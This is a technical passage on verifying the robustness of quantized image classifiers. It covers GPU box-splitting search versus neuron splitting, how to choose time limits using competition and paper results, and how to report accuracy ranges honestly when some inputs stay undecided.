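The boxes don't depend on each other, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. The verifier writes the centres of, say, 10,000 boxes into the rows of one matrix and their half-widths into the rows of another. Each layer still takes only two matrix multiplications for all 10,000 boxes. No thread has to wait for another to finish a different task, which was the difficulty with SAT solvers and linear programs.

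As printed, the algorithm processes one box at a time, and Lechner and colleagues don't report a batch size or how many boxes per second verification processes. Li, Zhong and colleagues give a batched version of the same loop for αβ-CROWN. It takes up to a fixed number of boxes off the stack, computes bounds for each, discards those it has proved, splits each of the others in two and puts the halves back. They say a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

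Memory limits the size of a batch. The MNIST network of Lechner and colleagues has five convolutional layers. The largest has 14 × 14 × 384 = 75,264 neurons if the layers pad the edges of the image, and the layer before it has 50,176. To compute the largest layer, the GPU has to hold the centres and half-widths of both, which take about 1 MB per box at 4 bytes per number. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists GPUs with 16 and 24 GB of memory for the competition, enough for at most 16,000 or 24,000 boxes at once.

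Waiting boxes take far less space because their limits need only two bytes per pixel. The stack also keeps their number small, because the verifier always continues with the newest boxes and so finishes one small region before it opens the next. If it took the oldest boxes first, the number of waiting boxes could double with every round of cuts.

The verifier starts with only one box, which leaves most of the GPU idle. It could halve 14 sides at once to get 16,384 boxes, but it would then miss any larger box that it could have proved whole. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) fills the GPU in a similar way by splitting on several neurons at once.

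The attacks take longer to run than the bounds. Each step of a gradient attack takes a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a seven-step attack like EQV's takes as long as 21 forward passes, compared with two for the bounds. On a robust image, this work is wasted. With the repaired test, the search is complete without any attacks, because it checks single images exactly. A sensible compromise is to run a thorough attack on the full box and a faster one on the parts. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) tries only one input per subproblem, the one where its lower bound is smallest, which takes one forward pass.

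### Which side to cut

Always cutting the widest side can waste a lot of work. Suppose the example with x from 4 to 7 has 20 more pixels that also range from 4 to 7 but don't affect the scores. All sides are equally wide, so the verifier may cut the 20 irrelevant ones first. Each of these cuts produces two boxes that are as hard to check as the one before. By the time the verifier cuts x, it has about a million such boxes, and it processes 4,194,303 boxes in total instead of 3.

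αβ-CROWN can choose better because its lower bound on the margin is a linear function of the pixels. It multiplies the size of each pixel's coefficient by the width of its side and cuts the side with the largest product. A pixel that doesn't matter has a coefficient of 0, so the verifier leaves it alone. Li, Zhong and colleagues often prefer this rule to cutting the widest side, although it isn't always better.

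Interval bounds don't have such coefficients, but a verifier could instead use the same gradients that train the network to estimate how much narrowing a side would improve the worst margin. Rounding and clipping would make the estimates rough, but this would only affect speed, because any order of cuts gives correct verdicts.

### Splitting on neurons instead

Even with a good choice of side, splitting one pixel's range in a large image barely narrows the neurons' intervals. In the first layer, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the widths of all 784 pixel ranges, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If the weights are equally large, halving one pixel's range narrows the interval by about 1 part in 1,568. Xu and colleagues write that splitting the inputs doesn't scale to images as large as those in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values.

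GPU verifiers for real-valued image classifiers therefore usually split on neurons. A ReLU neuron needs a linear relaxation only if its input can take both positive and negative values. For such a neuron, the verifier creates two subproblems, one where the input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The neuron is linear in each, so it no longer needs a relaxation. With m such neurons, there are at most 2ᵐ combinations of these choices, and the network is linear in each combination.

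The bounds have to reflect these extra conditions. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a split adds the condition x ≥ 0. The smallest value of x is now 0, but a bound computed from the box alone is still −1. *Beta-CROWN*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, accounts for the condition by subtracting a multiple of its left side, here βx with β ≥ 0. On the allowed inputs, x − βx is never larger than x, so its minimum over the whole box is a valid lower bound. With β = 1, this bound is 0, which is exact. Because the bound is valid for every β ≥ 0, the GPU can improve β with a few gradient steps and stop at any time. The resulting verifier was up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones that solved a linear program for each subproblem.

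Neuron splits can also contradict each other. Two neurons with inputs x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5 can't both be positive, but the search may still create that subproblem. Xu and colleagues point out that a verifier that can't recognise such empty subproblems may never finish, even after splitting every neuron. Their program calls a linear programming solver when it needs to check for them. Boxes don't have this problem, because each one contains at least one image.

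An advantage of neuron splitting is that proving one subproblem can help with the others. Suppose the verifier proves the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) then adds the condition that at least one of the two is active, which tightens the bounds in the rest of the search. Proving one box doesn't help with the other boxes in this way, because they contain different images.

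### Why steps suit neuron splitting less

According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers usually create one subproblem for each linear segment of the activation function. That gives two subproblems for a ReLU but up to 256 for an 8-bit neuron, one for each of its steps. A verifier could instead halve the range of steps repeatedly, but it would need up to eight splits to narrow one neuron to a single step, compared with one split for a ReLU. The first seven splits also help less than a ReLU split does, because the linear band around a rounding neuron stays at least one unit high until only one step is left.

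Cutting the input avoids these splits. A single cut can reduce the number of steps that many neurons span, and a neuron's interval becomes exact once it spans only one step. The method also works for quantized versions of smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Lechner and colleagues present theirs as the first complete verifier for such networks, whereas Ferrari and colleagues note that neuron splitting is complete only for piecewise linear functions.

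The two approaches can be combined. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a subproblem consists of a part of the input region and a set of fixed neurons, so a verifier may split either one. For a quantized network, it could split pixel ranges while only a few pixels matter, and otherwise restrict the steps of a few influential neurons. It would then need conditions like those of Wang and colleagues and would again have to recognise empty subproblems.

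A verifier can also compute tighter bounds for fewer subproblems. MN-BaB, a GPU verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, does this with constraints that link several neurons. It raised certified accuracy by up to 28% on some difficult real-valued networks. Ferrari and colleagues found that splitting with loose bounds becomes less effective on larger networks and on networks that weren't trained for verification. Lechner and colleagues, by contrast, train their networks to suit the crude bounds.

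### Current tools and rounding

None of the leading GPU verifiers is a ready replacement. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, comes closest. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it has precise bounds for the floor function, which rounds down, and can split both inputs and neurons. But its developers promise completeness only for ReLU networks. CORA, which came fourth, splits inputs and neurons together in GPU batches, but its entry doesn't mention rounding.

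αβ-CROWN won the competition. Li, Zhong and colleagues list some of the operations it supports, including hardtanh, which clips a number to a range, but not rounding. They explain that the program can handle any operation for which it can quickly compute a linear relaxation, so a developer could probably add the half-unit band for rounding.

The band alone would not make the search complete. In the example with scores 4h₁ + 1 and 4h₂, it only bounds the margin between −1 and 3, even when the box contains only x = 5. The developer would also have to replace the band with a constant when only one step is possible, as Debbas and colleagues do, and make the program split the box between whole numbers.

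In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues still described verification of quantized networks as limited. The exact methods they name use integer programming or SMT solvers.

### What the search costs

A larger version of the ⌊x/2⌋ example shows how quickly the number of boxes grows. It has n pixels, each from 4 to 7, and each pixel has its own pair of hidden neurons that both halve it and round down. The first class's score is the sum of the first neurons of all pairs, plus 1, and the second class's score is the sum of the second neurons. The second class wins ties, so the strict test applies.

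The true margin is always 1. In the interval bounds, however, each pixel that the verifier hasn't cut lowers the worst margin by 1. The verifier can't discard a box until it has cut all n pixels, and the number of boxes doubles with each one. The total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

For n = 1 this gives the three boxes of the original example. Suppose the GPU processes 100,000 boxes a second:

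| Time limit | Boxes within the limit | Largest n | Boxes for that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 million | 19 | 1,048,575 |
| 300 seconds | 30 million | 23 | 16,777,215 |
| 30 minutes | 180 million | 26 | 134,217,727 |
| 24 hours | 8.64 billion | 32 | 8,589,934,591 |

Running 90 times longer, for 30 minutes instead of 20 seconds, adds only seven pixels. Using a thousand GPUs would add about ten more pixels. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image behaved like this, the verifier would need more than 10²³⁶ boxes. The search is still much faster than trying every image. With 19 pixels, it takes 10.5 seconds, while trying all of the roughly 275 billion images at 200,000 a second would take 16 days.

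The speed of 100,000 boxes a second is an assumption, and the actual speed depends on the network. At that speed, the small MNIST classifier of Henzinger and colleagues, with 52,650 parameters, would need about 10 billion multiplications a second. The convolutional network of Lechner and colleagues would need about 67 trillion, again assuming that its layers pad the image. In the example, the verifier fails to prove almost half of the boxes directly. Running a seven-step attack on each of those would make the search about six times slower and reduce the largest n it can finish within 20 seconds from 19 to 17.

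The example is also harder for this method than it has to be. Each pixel affects only its own pair of neurons, so a verifier that used this structure could find the worst margin for each pixel separately and add up the results. For 19 pixels, that would take 57 boxes instead of about a million. This shortcut is rarely available in a trained network, where most neurons depend on many pixels. But few boxes there may need cuts along so many sides, especially if training has already tightened the bounds.

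## How many more inputs are decided as the time limit grows

Lechner and colleagues' tests of their GPU search show how much splitting achieves on trained networks rather than hand-built examples. They ran the search on all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. Each data set had its own 8-bit convolutional network, trained to suit interval bounds. The table compares the search's certified robust accuracy with the figures they quote for Henzinger and colleagues' CPU-based bit-vector tool. At radius 0, certified robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

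| Data | Radius | Bit-vector tool | GPU search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 1 | 99% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | 4 | 53% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 76% | 80.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 36% | 59.8% |

The 99% can exceed the same network's accuracy of 97.1% because Henzinger and colleagues checked only a small sample of images that the network classifies correctly.

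At radius 4 the GPU search leads by 43 and 24 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't isolate the GPU's effect because the networks differ. The older MNIST network has 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers. The newer one has 8-bit numbers and between 3.3 and 6.2 million parameters, depending on whether its layers pad the image. Its size and bit width probably make it harder to verify, but its certified training, which the older networks lacked, makes it much easier. A fair test would run both verifiers on the same weights and images, which Lechner and colleagues did not do.

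The bit-vector tool's low scores at radius 4 also come mostly from unfinished searches rather than counterexamples, since it solved only about half of its images there.

### What splitting added

Lechner and colleagues also ran a version that never splits. It bounds the full box once, runs a gradient attack on it and gives up if both fail. These are the shares of images that each version left undecided:

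| Data and radius | Without splitting | With splitting | Extra images decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0 |
| MNIST, 4 | 3.51% | 3.47% | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 3.96% | 3.93% | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 19.23% | 18.51% | 72 |

These percentages must be the images whose robustness could not be determined, as the paper's text describes them, although the caption reads "can be determined". The verifier proved 95.6% of the MNIST images robust at radius 4, so it can't have decided only 3.47% of them.

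The search therefore accounts for very little of the lead over the bit-vector tool. Even if all the extra decisions at radius 4 were proofs, they would make up 0.04 of the 43 points on MNIST and 0.72 of the 24 points on Fashion-MNIST. Lechner and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gains to training.

Some of the 72 extra decisions may not need splitting. The search repeats its attack in every box it can't prove, whereas the version without splitting attacks only the full box. Lechner and colleagues don't report how many of the 72 were counterexamples. A better baseline would spend the same 20 seconds restarting the attack from different points in the full box.

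The small gain makes sense given how few pixel ranges the search can halve. At the 100,000 boxes a second assumed in the previous section, 20 seconds are enough to halve the ranges of 19 pixels in every combination. If all 784 pixel ranges and all the weights of a first-layer neuron are equally large, this narrows the neuron's interval by 1.2%, compared with 1.5% after 300 seconds and 2.0% after 24 hours. The search can therefore prove an image robust only if the bounds on the full box almost proved it, or if a few pixels matter far more than the rest and the verifier happens to halve their ranges. A better rule for choosing which range to halve would probably help more than a longer time limit.

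### The cost of each extra decision

If one GPU checks the 10,000 images one after another at radius 4, the undecided images take up most of the total time, because each one uses the whole time limit.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images undecided after 20 seconds | 347 | 1,851 |
| Time spent on them | 1.9 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Extra images decided by splitting | 4 | 72 |
| Time on undecided images per extra decision | 29 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
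| Time on the same images with a 300-second limit, at most | 28.9 hours | 154 hours |

The 72 successful searches on Fashion-MNIST took at most 24 minutes together. The other 10.3 hours produced no verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues give no results for longer limits, so the number of images that would be decided in the 154 hours is a guess. One possible assumption is that each doubling of the number of boxes decides the same number of images. Twenty seconds allow about 21 doublings from a single box, so each would have decided three or four of the 72 images. Going from 20 to 300 seconds adds nearly four more doublings, which would decide about 13 more images and take up to 144 extra hours, or 11 hours per image. The true number of extra images could be several times higher or lower, but it would have to be far higher to make the longer limit worthwhile.

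A GPU could also process boxes from several images in one batch. This would use the hardware better at the start of each search, when a single image has only a few boxes. It would save little time once every search has enough boxes to fill the GPU.

### What longer runs bought with solvers

Time limits matter more for the bit-vector tool. On MNIST, its median running time was at most 5 seconds, but its mean was 90 seconds. It solved 318 images in 7.9 hours, so the slower half took at least 7.6 hours. A limit of 20 seconds per image would have kept at least 159 of the 318 verdicts and cut the total time on these images to at most 1.1 hours.

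The longer runs were worthwhile here because the slower half took only about three minutes per image on average. That average excludes the 73 images that the tool never solved, which all ran until the time limit. The mean on Fashion-MNIST was 49 seconds.

Huang and colleagues ran their verifier EQV, which combines bounds, an attack and an integer programming solver, with time limits of 300 seconds and 30 minutes. The table shows how many MNIST images stayed undecided. The last two columns give totals for radii 4, 8, 12 and 16, with 100 images at each radius.

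| Network | Radius 8, 300 s | Radius 8, 30 min | All radii, 300 s | All radii, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 16 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | 32 | 16 | 181 | 90 |
| 3 hidden layers of 100 | 72 | 49 | 209 | 177 |
| 2 hidden layers of 256 | 55 | 51 | 192 | 180 |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 87 | 82 | 272 | 263 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 4 | 1 | 25 | 4 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 3 | 1 | 49 | 16 |

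Raising the time limit sixfold reduced the number of undecided cases from 962 to 746 out of 2,800. Huang and colleagues call EQV's improvement marginal, which is fair for the larger networks but not for the smaller ones. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the number of undecided cases halved. The 91 extra decisions took at most 50 minutes each on average, including the time spent on images that stayed undecided. With two layers of 512 neurons, the longer limit added only nine decisions, which took at least 12 hours each on the same basis.

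The number of images left undecided at a short time limit is a poor guide to how many more will be decided with a longer one. At the short limit, 181 images were undecided for the network with two layers of 100 neurons and 192 for the network with two layers of 256. The longer limit reduced the first total by half but the second by only 6%.

These comparisons assume that Huang and colleagues used the same images for both time limits, which they don't state. The results are consistent with that assumption, since the longer limit doesn't leave more images undecided for any of the 28 combinations of network and radius.

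The paper also doesn't say whether the 30-minute runs used 20 threads, as its test of parallel solving did. If so, some of the improvement came from the threads, but not much of it for the smaller networks, where the threads alone gained less than 10%.

### Why the largest safe radius is the hardest

Near the largest radius at which the network is still robust, neither bounds nor attacks work well. A simple model shows how the computation grows there. Suppose ten pixels affect the margin between the original class and its only rival, which wins ties. The margin starts at 100 and falls by 1 for each step that any of these pixels is raised. The worst margin within radius r is therefore 100 − 10r, so the largest safe radius is 9. Suppose also that the interval bound for a box is too low by ten times the half-width of its widest side.

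| Radius | True worst margin | Bound on the full box | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 20 | none |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | halve each side once near the worst corner |
| 7 | 30 | −40 | halve each side twice there |
| 9 | 10 | −80 | halve each side three or four times there |
| 10 | 0 | −100 | find the only counterexample |
| 12 | −20 | −140 | find one of about 30 million counterexamples |

As the radius approaches 9, the true margin shrinks and the error of the bound grows, so the verifier needs ever smaller boxes around the worst corner. Each round of halving can turn one box into up to 1,024. At radius 10 a proof is no longer possible, but only one combination of the ten pixels is a counterexample, compared with about 30 million at radius 12.

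In this model, an attack that follows the gradient reaches the worst corner directly. The gradient used to attack a real quantized network does not account for rounding and varies from point to point, so an attack is much more likely to succeed when there are many counterexamples.

EQV's results follow the same pattern. These are its verdicts after 30 minutes on the network with three hidden layers:

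| Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 8 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| 12 | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| 16 | 0% | 46% | 54% |

Different images have different safe radii, so verification is difficult over a wide range of radii. The share of undecided images peaks at radius 12, where few proofs succeed and counterexamples are still hard to find. On the convolutional network with four channels, the share also peaks at radius 12, but at only 3%.

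The radius can matter more than the time limit. On the network with three hidden layers, EQV left 72 of 100 images undecided at radius 8 after 300 seconds. Raising the limit to 30 minutes reduced this to 49, while lowering the radius to 4 reduced it to 5 at the original time limit. However, proofs at radius 4 are weaker and don't help a user who needs radius 8.

A user who checks several radii can reuse verdicts. A proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius. For each image, the user only needs to check the radii between the largest one proved robust and the smallest one with a counterexample.

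### Time limits in the 2026 competition

Competition time limits depend on the organisers' computing budget as well as on the difficulty of the tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a six-hour cap on the total time limit for each benchmark, which two benchmarks exceed. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the limit for each task. The ACAS Xu benchmark, on aircraft collision avoidance, has 186 tasks, so each gets 116 seconds. Across the competition, task limits range from 20 seconds to an average of one hour in a benchmark with six tasks.

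One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a gradient attack, computes linear bounds and then stops, much like the version of the GPU search that never splits. The next table compares it with αβ-CROWN, which won again in 2026, to help judge what the extra time achieves.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit per task | SuperSimple | αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 20 s | 823 | 1,080 |
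| Malware classification | 150 | 100 s on average | 149 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 100 s | 33 | 160 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 92 | 186 |

On malware classification, a complete search adds only one verdict, as it does on MNIST. On ACAS Xu it doubles the number of verdicts. Those networks have only five inputs, so a few splits shrink the input box considerably. The difference on CIFAR-100 is partly artificial, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images that simple linear bounds could already prove. The two tools also use different bounds and attacks, so splitting isn't the only cause of the differences.

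Start-up time matters when the limit is short. αβ-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, more than a quarter of a 20-second limit. Ladner and colleagues measure start-up time on tiny networks and adjust each tool's limits to compensate. When a paper gives only a number of seconds, it is often unclear whether that includes loading the network.

Long time limits don't decide every task either. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran αβ-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per task on 60,000 tasks from six image classifiers with certified training. It left 2,994 tasks undecided after spending 832 hours on them. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

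Kaulen then chose 60 of the tasks for the competition. In the original runs, 24 of them had taken less than 100 seconds, 18 had taken longer and 18 had not finished. In the competition, αβ-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 with an average limit of 360 seconds, which was shorter than in the original runs. It must have decided at least 14 of the 36 that had taken longer or not finished. Better settings may have helped, since the original runs used the standard ones, but some of the 14 may have needed only 100 to 360 seconds.

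The competition included quantized networks, but the only ones in the benchmarks that the report describes are binarized. A few benchmark descriptions are missing, so another benchmark could include an 8-bit network. The three binarized networks classify traffic signs, and two of them also contain some real-valued parameters. Their benchmark has 45 tasks, with radii from 1 to 15 and a time limit of 480 seconds. αβ-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 tasks, Vibecheck (a new verifier written with an AI coding tool) in 22, and PyRAT in one. No tool proved robustness in any task.

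These results look poor compared with the times of milliseconds that Jia and Rinard reported for binarized networks, but Jia and Rinard trained their networks to suit their solver, and the competition entrants are mostly general tools for real-valued networks. The competition results don't show how quickly current tools could verify an 8-bit image classifier.

Some applications need many verdicts to produce one result, so each call to the verifier needs a short time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses αβ-CROWN to find a small part of a network, called a circuit, that provably behaves almost like the whole network over a range of inputs. The basic method tries removing one component at a time and calls the verifier each time. With 1,000 components and 20 seconds per call, this takes up to 5.6 hours. A more thorough method repeats the process until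 no single component can be removed, which may need about a million calls, or up to 231 days at the same limit. A binary search needs only about ten calls but gives a weaker guarantee that the circuit is small. If a call times out, the safe choice is to keep the component, so short limits make the circuit larger but don't invalidate the proof.

### Choosing a limit

Since undecided images dominate the cost, it makes sense to measure a few of them before fixing a limit for all. A reasonable procedure is:

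1. Run the bounds and a thorough attack on every image, without splitting.
2. Pick 100 of the remaining images at random and run the full search on them with the longest limit that seems affordable. Record when each search finishes.
3. For every shorter limit, use these times to estimate how many of the remaining images the search would decide and how many hours it would take.
4. Choose the limit beyond which another decision costs more than it is worth.

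On Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, the first step leaves 1,923 images. Testing 100 of them with a 300-second limit takes at most 8.3 hours, compared with 160 hours for all of them. If none of the 100 searches finishes between 20 and 300 seconds, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the remaining images would, which is at most 57. The user can then decide whether those are worth up to 150 more hours.

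A sound verifier's proofs are valid at any time limit, so choosing the limit after seeing some results doesn't make any verdict less reliable. That choice can affect how the share of undecided inputs looks in a report (see the next section).

The main run can also proceed in rounds, for example with total limits of 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds per image. The user stops when a round decides too few new images for the time it took. The GPU search loses no work between rounds if it saves its stack, which takes little space. An integer programming solver is harder to pause, and restarting it repeats all its earlier work. If each limit is four times the previous one, the earlier attempts on an image together take at most about a third of the final time limit.

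A verifier that uses a solver can also set a time limit for each box. It first runs the solver on the full box with a short limit. If the solver doesn't finish, the verifier cuts the box in two and gives each half a longer limit, and so on. The pieces are separate problems, so 20 CPU cores can each work on a different one. This may use the cores better than sharing a single solver run among 20 threads, which helped EQV little.

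The time limit has to grow because a cut doesn't always make the problem easier. Suppose the solver needs 60 seconds for the full box, and the verifier cuts the box along pixels that don't matter, so every part also needs 60 seconds. With a fixed limit of 10 seconds, the number of unsolved boxes would keep doubling. If the limit starts at 10 seconds and grows with each cut, it eventually exceeds 60 seconds, and the solver finishes every part.

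| Growth of the limit per cut | Parts when the solver succeeds | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32 | 3,130 s |
| 2 times | 8 | 690 s |
| 4 times | 4 | 330 s |

Increasing the time limit quickly is better here because the cuts are useless. If each cut made the parts much easier, a slower increase would keep the verifier from spending a long time on a large box it should have cut. To find out which case applies, the user can run the solver on some of the full boxes from the 100 test images and on their halves, then compare the times. The verifier still needs a limit for the whole image, because the number of parts can double with every cut. If the limit for each part starts at 10 seconds and grows by half at each level, the first three levels take up to 130 seconds in total, and the fourth can add another 270.

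## What can be claimed when some inputs stay undecided

Whatever time limit the user chooses, the verifier usually leaves some images undecided. Each of these images is either robust or not, and the user doesn't know which. At ε = 4, Lechner and colleagues certified 59.8% of the Fashion-MNIST test images with their 20-second GPU search and left 18.51% undecided. If none of the undecided images is robust, the true robust accuracy is 59.8%. If all of them are robust and the network classifies them correctly, it is 78.3%. The honest result is therefore a range:

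certified share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified share + undecided share

| Data and radius | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 98.8% | 0.35% | 98.8% to 99.2% |
| MNIST, 4 | 95.6% | 3.47% | 95.6% to 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 80.0% | 3.93% | 80.0% to 83.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 59.8% | 18.51% | 59.8% to 78.3% |

The upper end may be too high, because the network may misclassify some of the undecided images, and those can't count towards robust accuracy whatever a longer search would find. If the 13.7% of test images that the Fashion-MNIST network misclassifies were all undecided, the upper end at ε = 4 would fall from 78.3% to 64.6%. Lechner and colleagues don't report how many of the undecided images were misclassified. Finding out takes one forward pass per undecided image, which is less computation in total than the search spends on a single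 hard image.

When many inputs stay undecided, the possible range for the share of robust inputs is wide and supports few claims. On the network with three hidden layers at radius 8, EQV proved 45% of the images robust in 30-minute searches and left 49% undecided, so the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 94%.

Ranges also limit comparisons between networks. If one network's range is 60% to 78% and another's is 65% to 70%, either could be more robust. The second has the higher certified share, but that may only be because it is easier to verify.

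The range depends on the time limit, so a report needs to state the limit. If the user first ran 100 images with a 300-second limit to choose a shorter limit for the rest, those longer searches may have decided some images that the shorter limit would have left undecided. Those verdicts are valid, but they make the undecided share lower than it would be with the shorter limit alone.

### Dropping the undecided inputs

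Some papers leave undecided inputs out of their percentages. For Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4, this would give 59.8 / 81.49 = 73.4%. This assumes that the undecided images are robust as often as the decided ones, but the undecided images are mostly difficult ones, whose largest safe radius is close to the radius being checked.

Dropping the undecided images can make the percentage of robust images depend more on the verifier than on the network. For the same network, a verifier that only computes bounds would give 100%, because it never finds a counterexample, and one that only runs attacks would give 0%, because it never proves robustness. In the EQV example, dropping the undecided images turns a range of 45% to 94% into a single figure of 88%.

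Giacobbe and colleagues' comparison of bit widths is weakened by timeouts, which led them to drop 56 of the 300 images. Of the remaining 244, one (0.4%) was robust before quantization to 10 bits but not after. Among all 300, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 19%. The upper end is probably much too high, since some of the timeouts may have occurred at other bit widths.

Leaving out the circuits whose checks timed out did little harm in Hadad and colleagues' main circuit experiment. They tested whether circuits found by trying a few inputs still behave like the whole network when those inputs change slightly. The verifier had 45 seconds of search time per check. The last column of the table shows the range of possible results if the omitted circuits could have had any outcome.

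| Data | Circuits | Timeouts | Robust, timeouts dropped | Robust, timeouts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19.0% to 20.0% |
| Traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% to 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46.0% to 47.0% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9.0% to 14.0% |

Hadad and colleagues conclude that these circuits are far less robust than circuits built with a proof at every step, which are all robust. This conclusion would hold whatever the outcome for the nine missing circuits.

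A second experiment left many more cases undecided. The search for a circuit fixed the rest of the network at either zero or average values, and the verifier then checked whether the circuit still worked when the rest of the network took other realistic values. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the cases timed out, even with 120 seconds per check. Of the other 69%, 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros were robust, compared with 33.3% of those found with averages. Counting the timeouts as either all non-robust or all robust gives ranges of 32% to 63% for zeros and 23% to 54% for averages. Both ranges are well below 100%, so the main conclusion holds, but they overlap too much to show that zeros work better than averages.

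Excluding undecided inputs is harmless if the conclusion would be the same whether all of them were robust or none were. It is also harmless if the result is missing for a reason unrelated to the input, such as a power cut, because the remaining inputs are then a smaller random sample.

### From the tested images to new ones

A verdict on a tested image has no sampling error. If a verifier certifies 88 of 100 randomly chosen images, the network is robust at those 88. The share of new images it would certify is estimated at 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 94%.

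This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for yes-or-no samples. A random sample of 100 images would include 88 or more certified images just 2.5% of the time if the verifier could certify only 80% of all images, and 88 or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it could certify 94%.

Undecided images widen the interval for true robust accuracy. Suppose 7 of the other 12 images are undecided and 5 have counterexamples. Then between 88 and 95 of the tested images are robust. The lower end of the interval for new images comes from the 88 and stays at 80%, while the upper end comes from the 95 and rises to 98%.

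With all 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images, sampling error adds only about one point at each end, which widens the range from 59.8%–78.3% to about 58.8%–79.1%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the undecided images, so testing more images would hardly help. When only 100 images are tested and few are undecided, testing more images would help more than searching longer, although halving the sampling error takes about four times as many images.

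These intervals assume that the test images are a random sample of what the network will encounter. Results on clean test photographs may be a poor guide to how the network handles images from a camera with a dirty lens. The developer also has to choose the network before looking at the results. If a developer verifies ten versions on the same 100 images and releases the best one, that version's score is partly due to luck, and a fair estimate requires new images.

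### Testing before release and checking in live use

A 20-second limit per image is practical before release. Even if every search used the full limit, 10,000 images would take about 56 hours on one GPU, and the developer only has to do this once per version of the network.

The verifier is far too slow for live use. In the 20 seconds it can take to check one frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 600 frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels 278 metres. With 600 GPUs, the verifier could keep up with the camera, but each verdict could still arrive 20 seconds late.

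A faster live check would be useful because a system in use sees only a frame that someone may already have altered. If the check proves that the network is robust at that frame, and the alteration is within the radius, then the network would give the original frame the same class, although that class may still be wrong.

Interval bounds might be fast enough. They take about two forward passes, so a chip that can run the network 90 times a second could classify and bound 30 frames a second. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4, the bounds alone would prove robustness for nearly as many images as the 20-second search, because splitting decided only 72 more of the 10,000. But up to 40% of the images would still have no proof. A car can't brake that often, so the system would need another fallback for them, such as a second sensor or a human operator.

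### What to do with an undecided input

Before release, the user has more options, each with a cost:

| Choice | What the user gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search longer | An exact verdict on some of the images | Possibly hours of GPU time per extra verdict |
| Use a smaller radius | A proof for smaller changes | No proof for changes between the two radii |
| Retrain the network | Possibly a network that is easier to verify | Training time, and often lower accuracy |
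| Count the input as not robust | A safe lower limit on robust accuracy | Some robust inputs count as failures |
| Use a statistical guarantee | A limit on how common counterexamples are | Rare counterexamples remain possible |

For an image undecided at ε = 4, finding the largest radius that the verifier can prove robust takes at most two more searches, first at 2 and then at 1 or 3. The image still counts as undecided at ε = 4. Retraining invalidates every earlier verdict, because a proof holds only for the exact weights checked. The developer has to verify all the images again.

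Certified robust accuracy counts undecided inputs as not robust. This is safe for a claim such as "the network is robust on at least 59.8% of the test images", but it can mislead in comparisons. Suppose a network is robust on 90 of 100 images both before and after quantization. The verifier fails to decide 2 of the 90 before quantization and 12 afterwards, because rounding makes its bounds looser. The certified share then falls from 88% to 78%, although the network is still robust on 90 images.

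### Statistical guarantees within a box

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from classifying random images from the box. If the class stays the same in 3,000 draws, the user can be 95% confident that it changes in less than about 0.1% of the box. Fewer draws give a much weaker guarantee. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fault that affects 1% of inputs, which 100 random draws miss 37% of the time.

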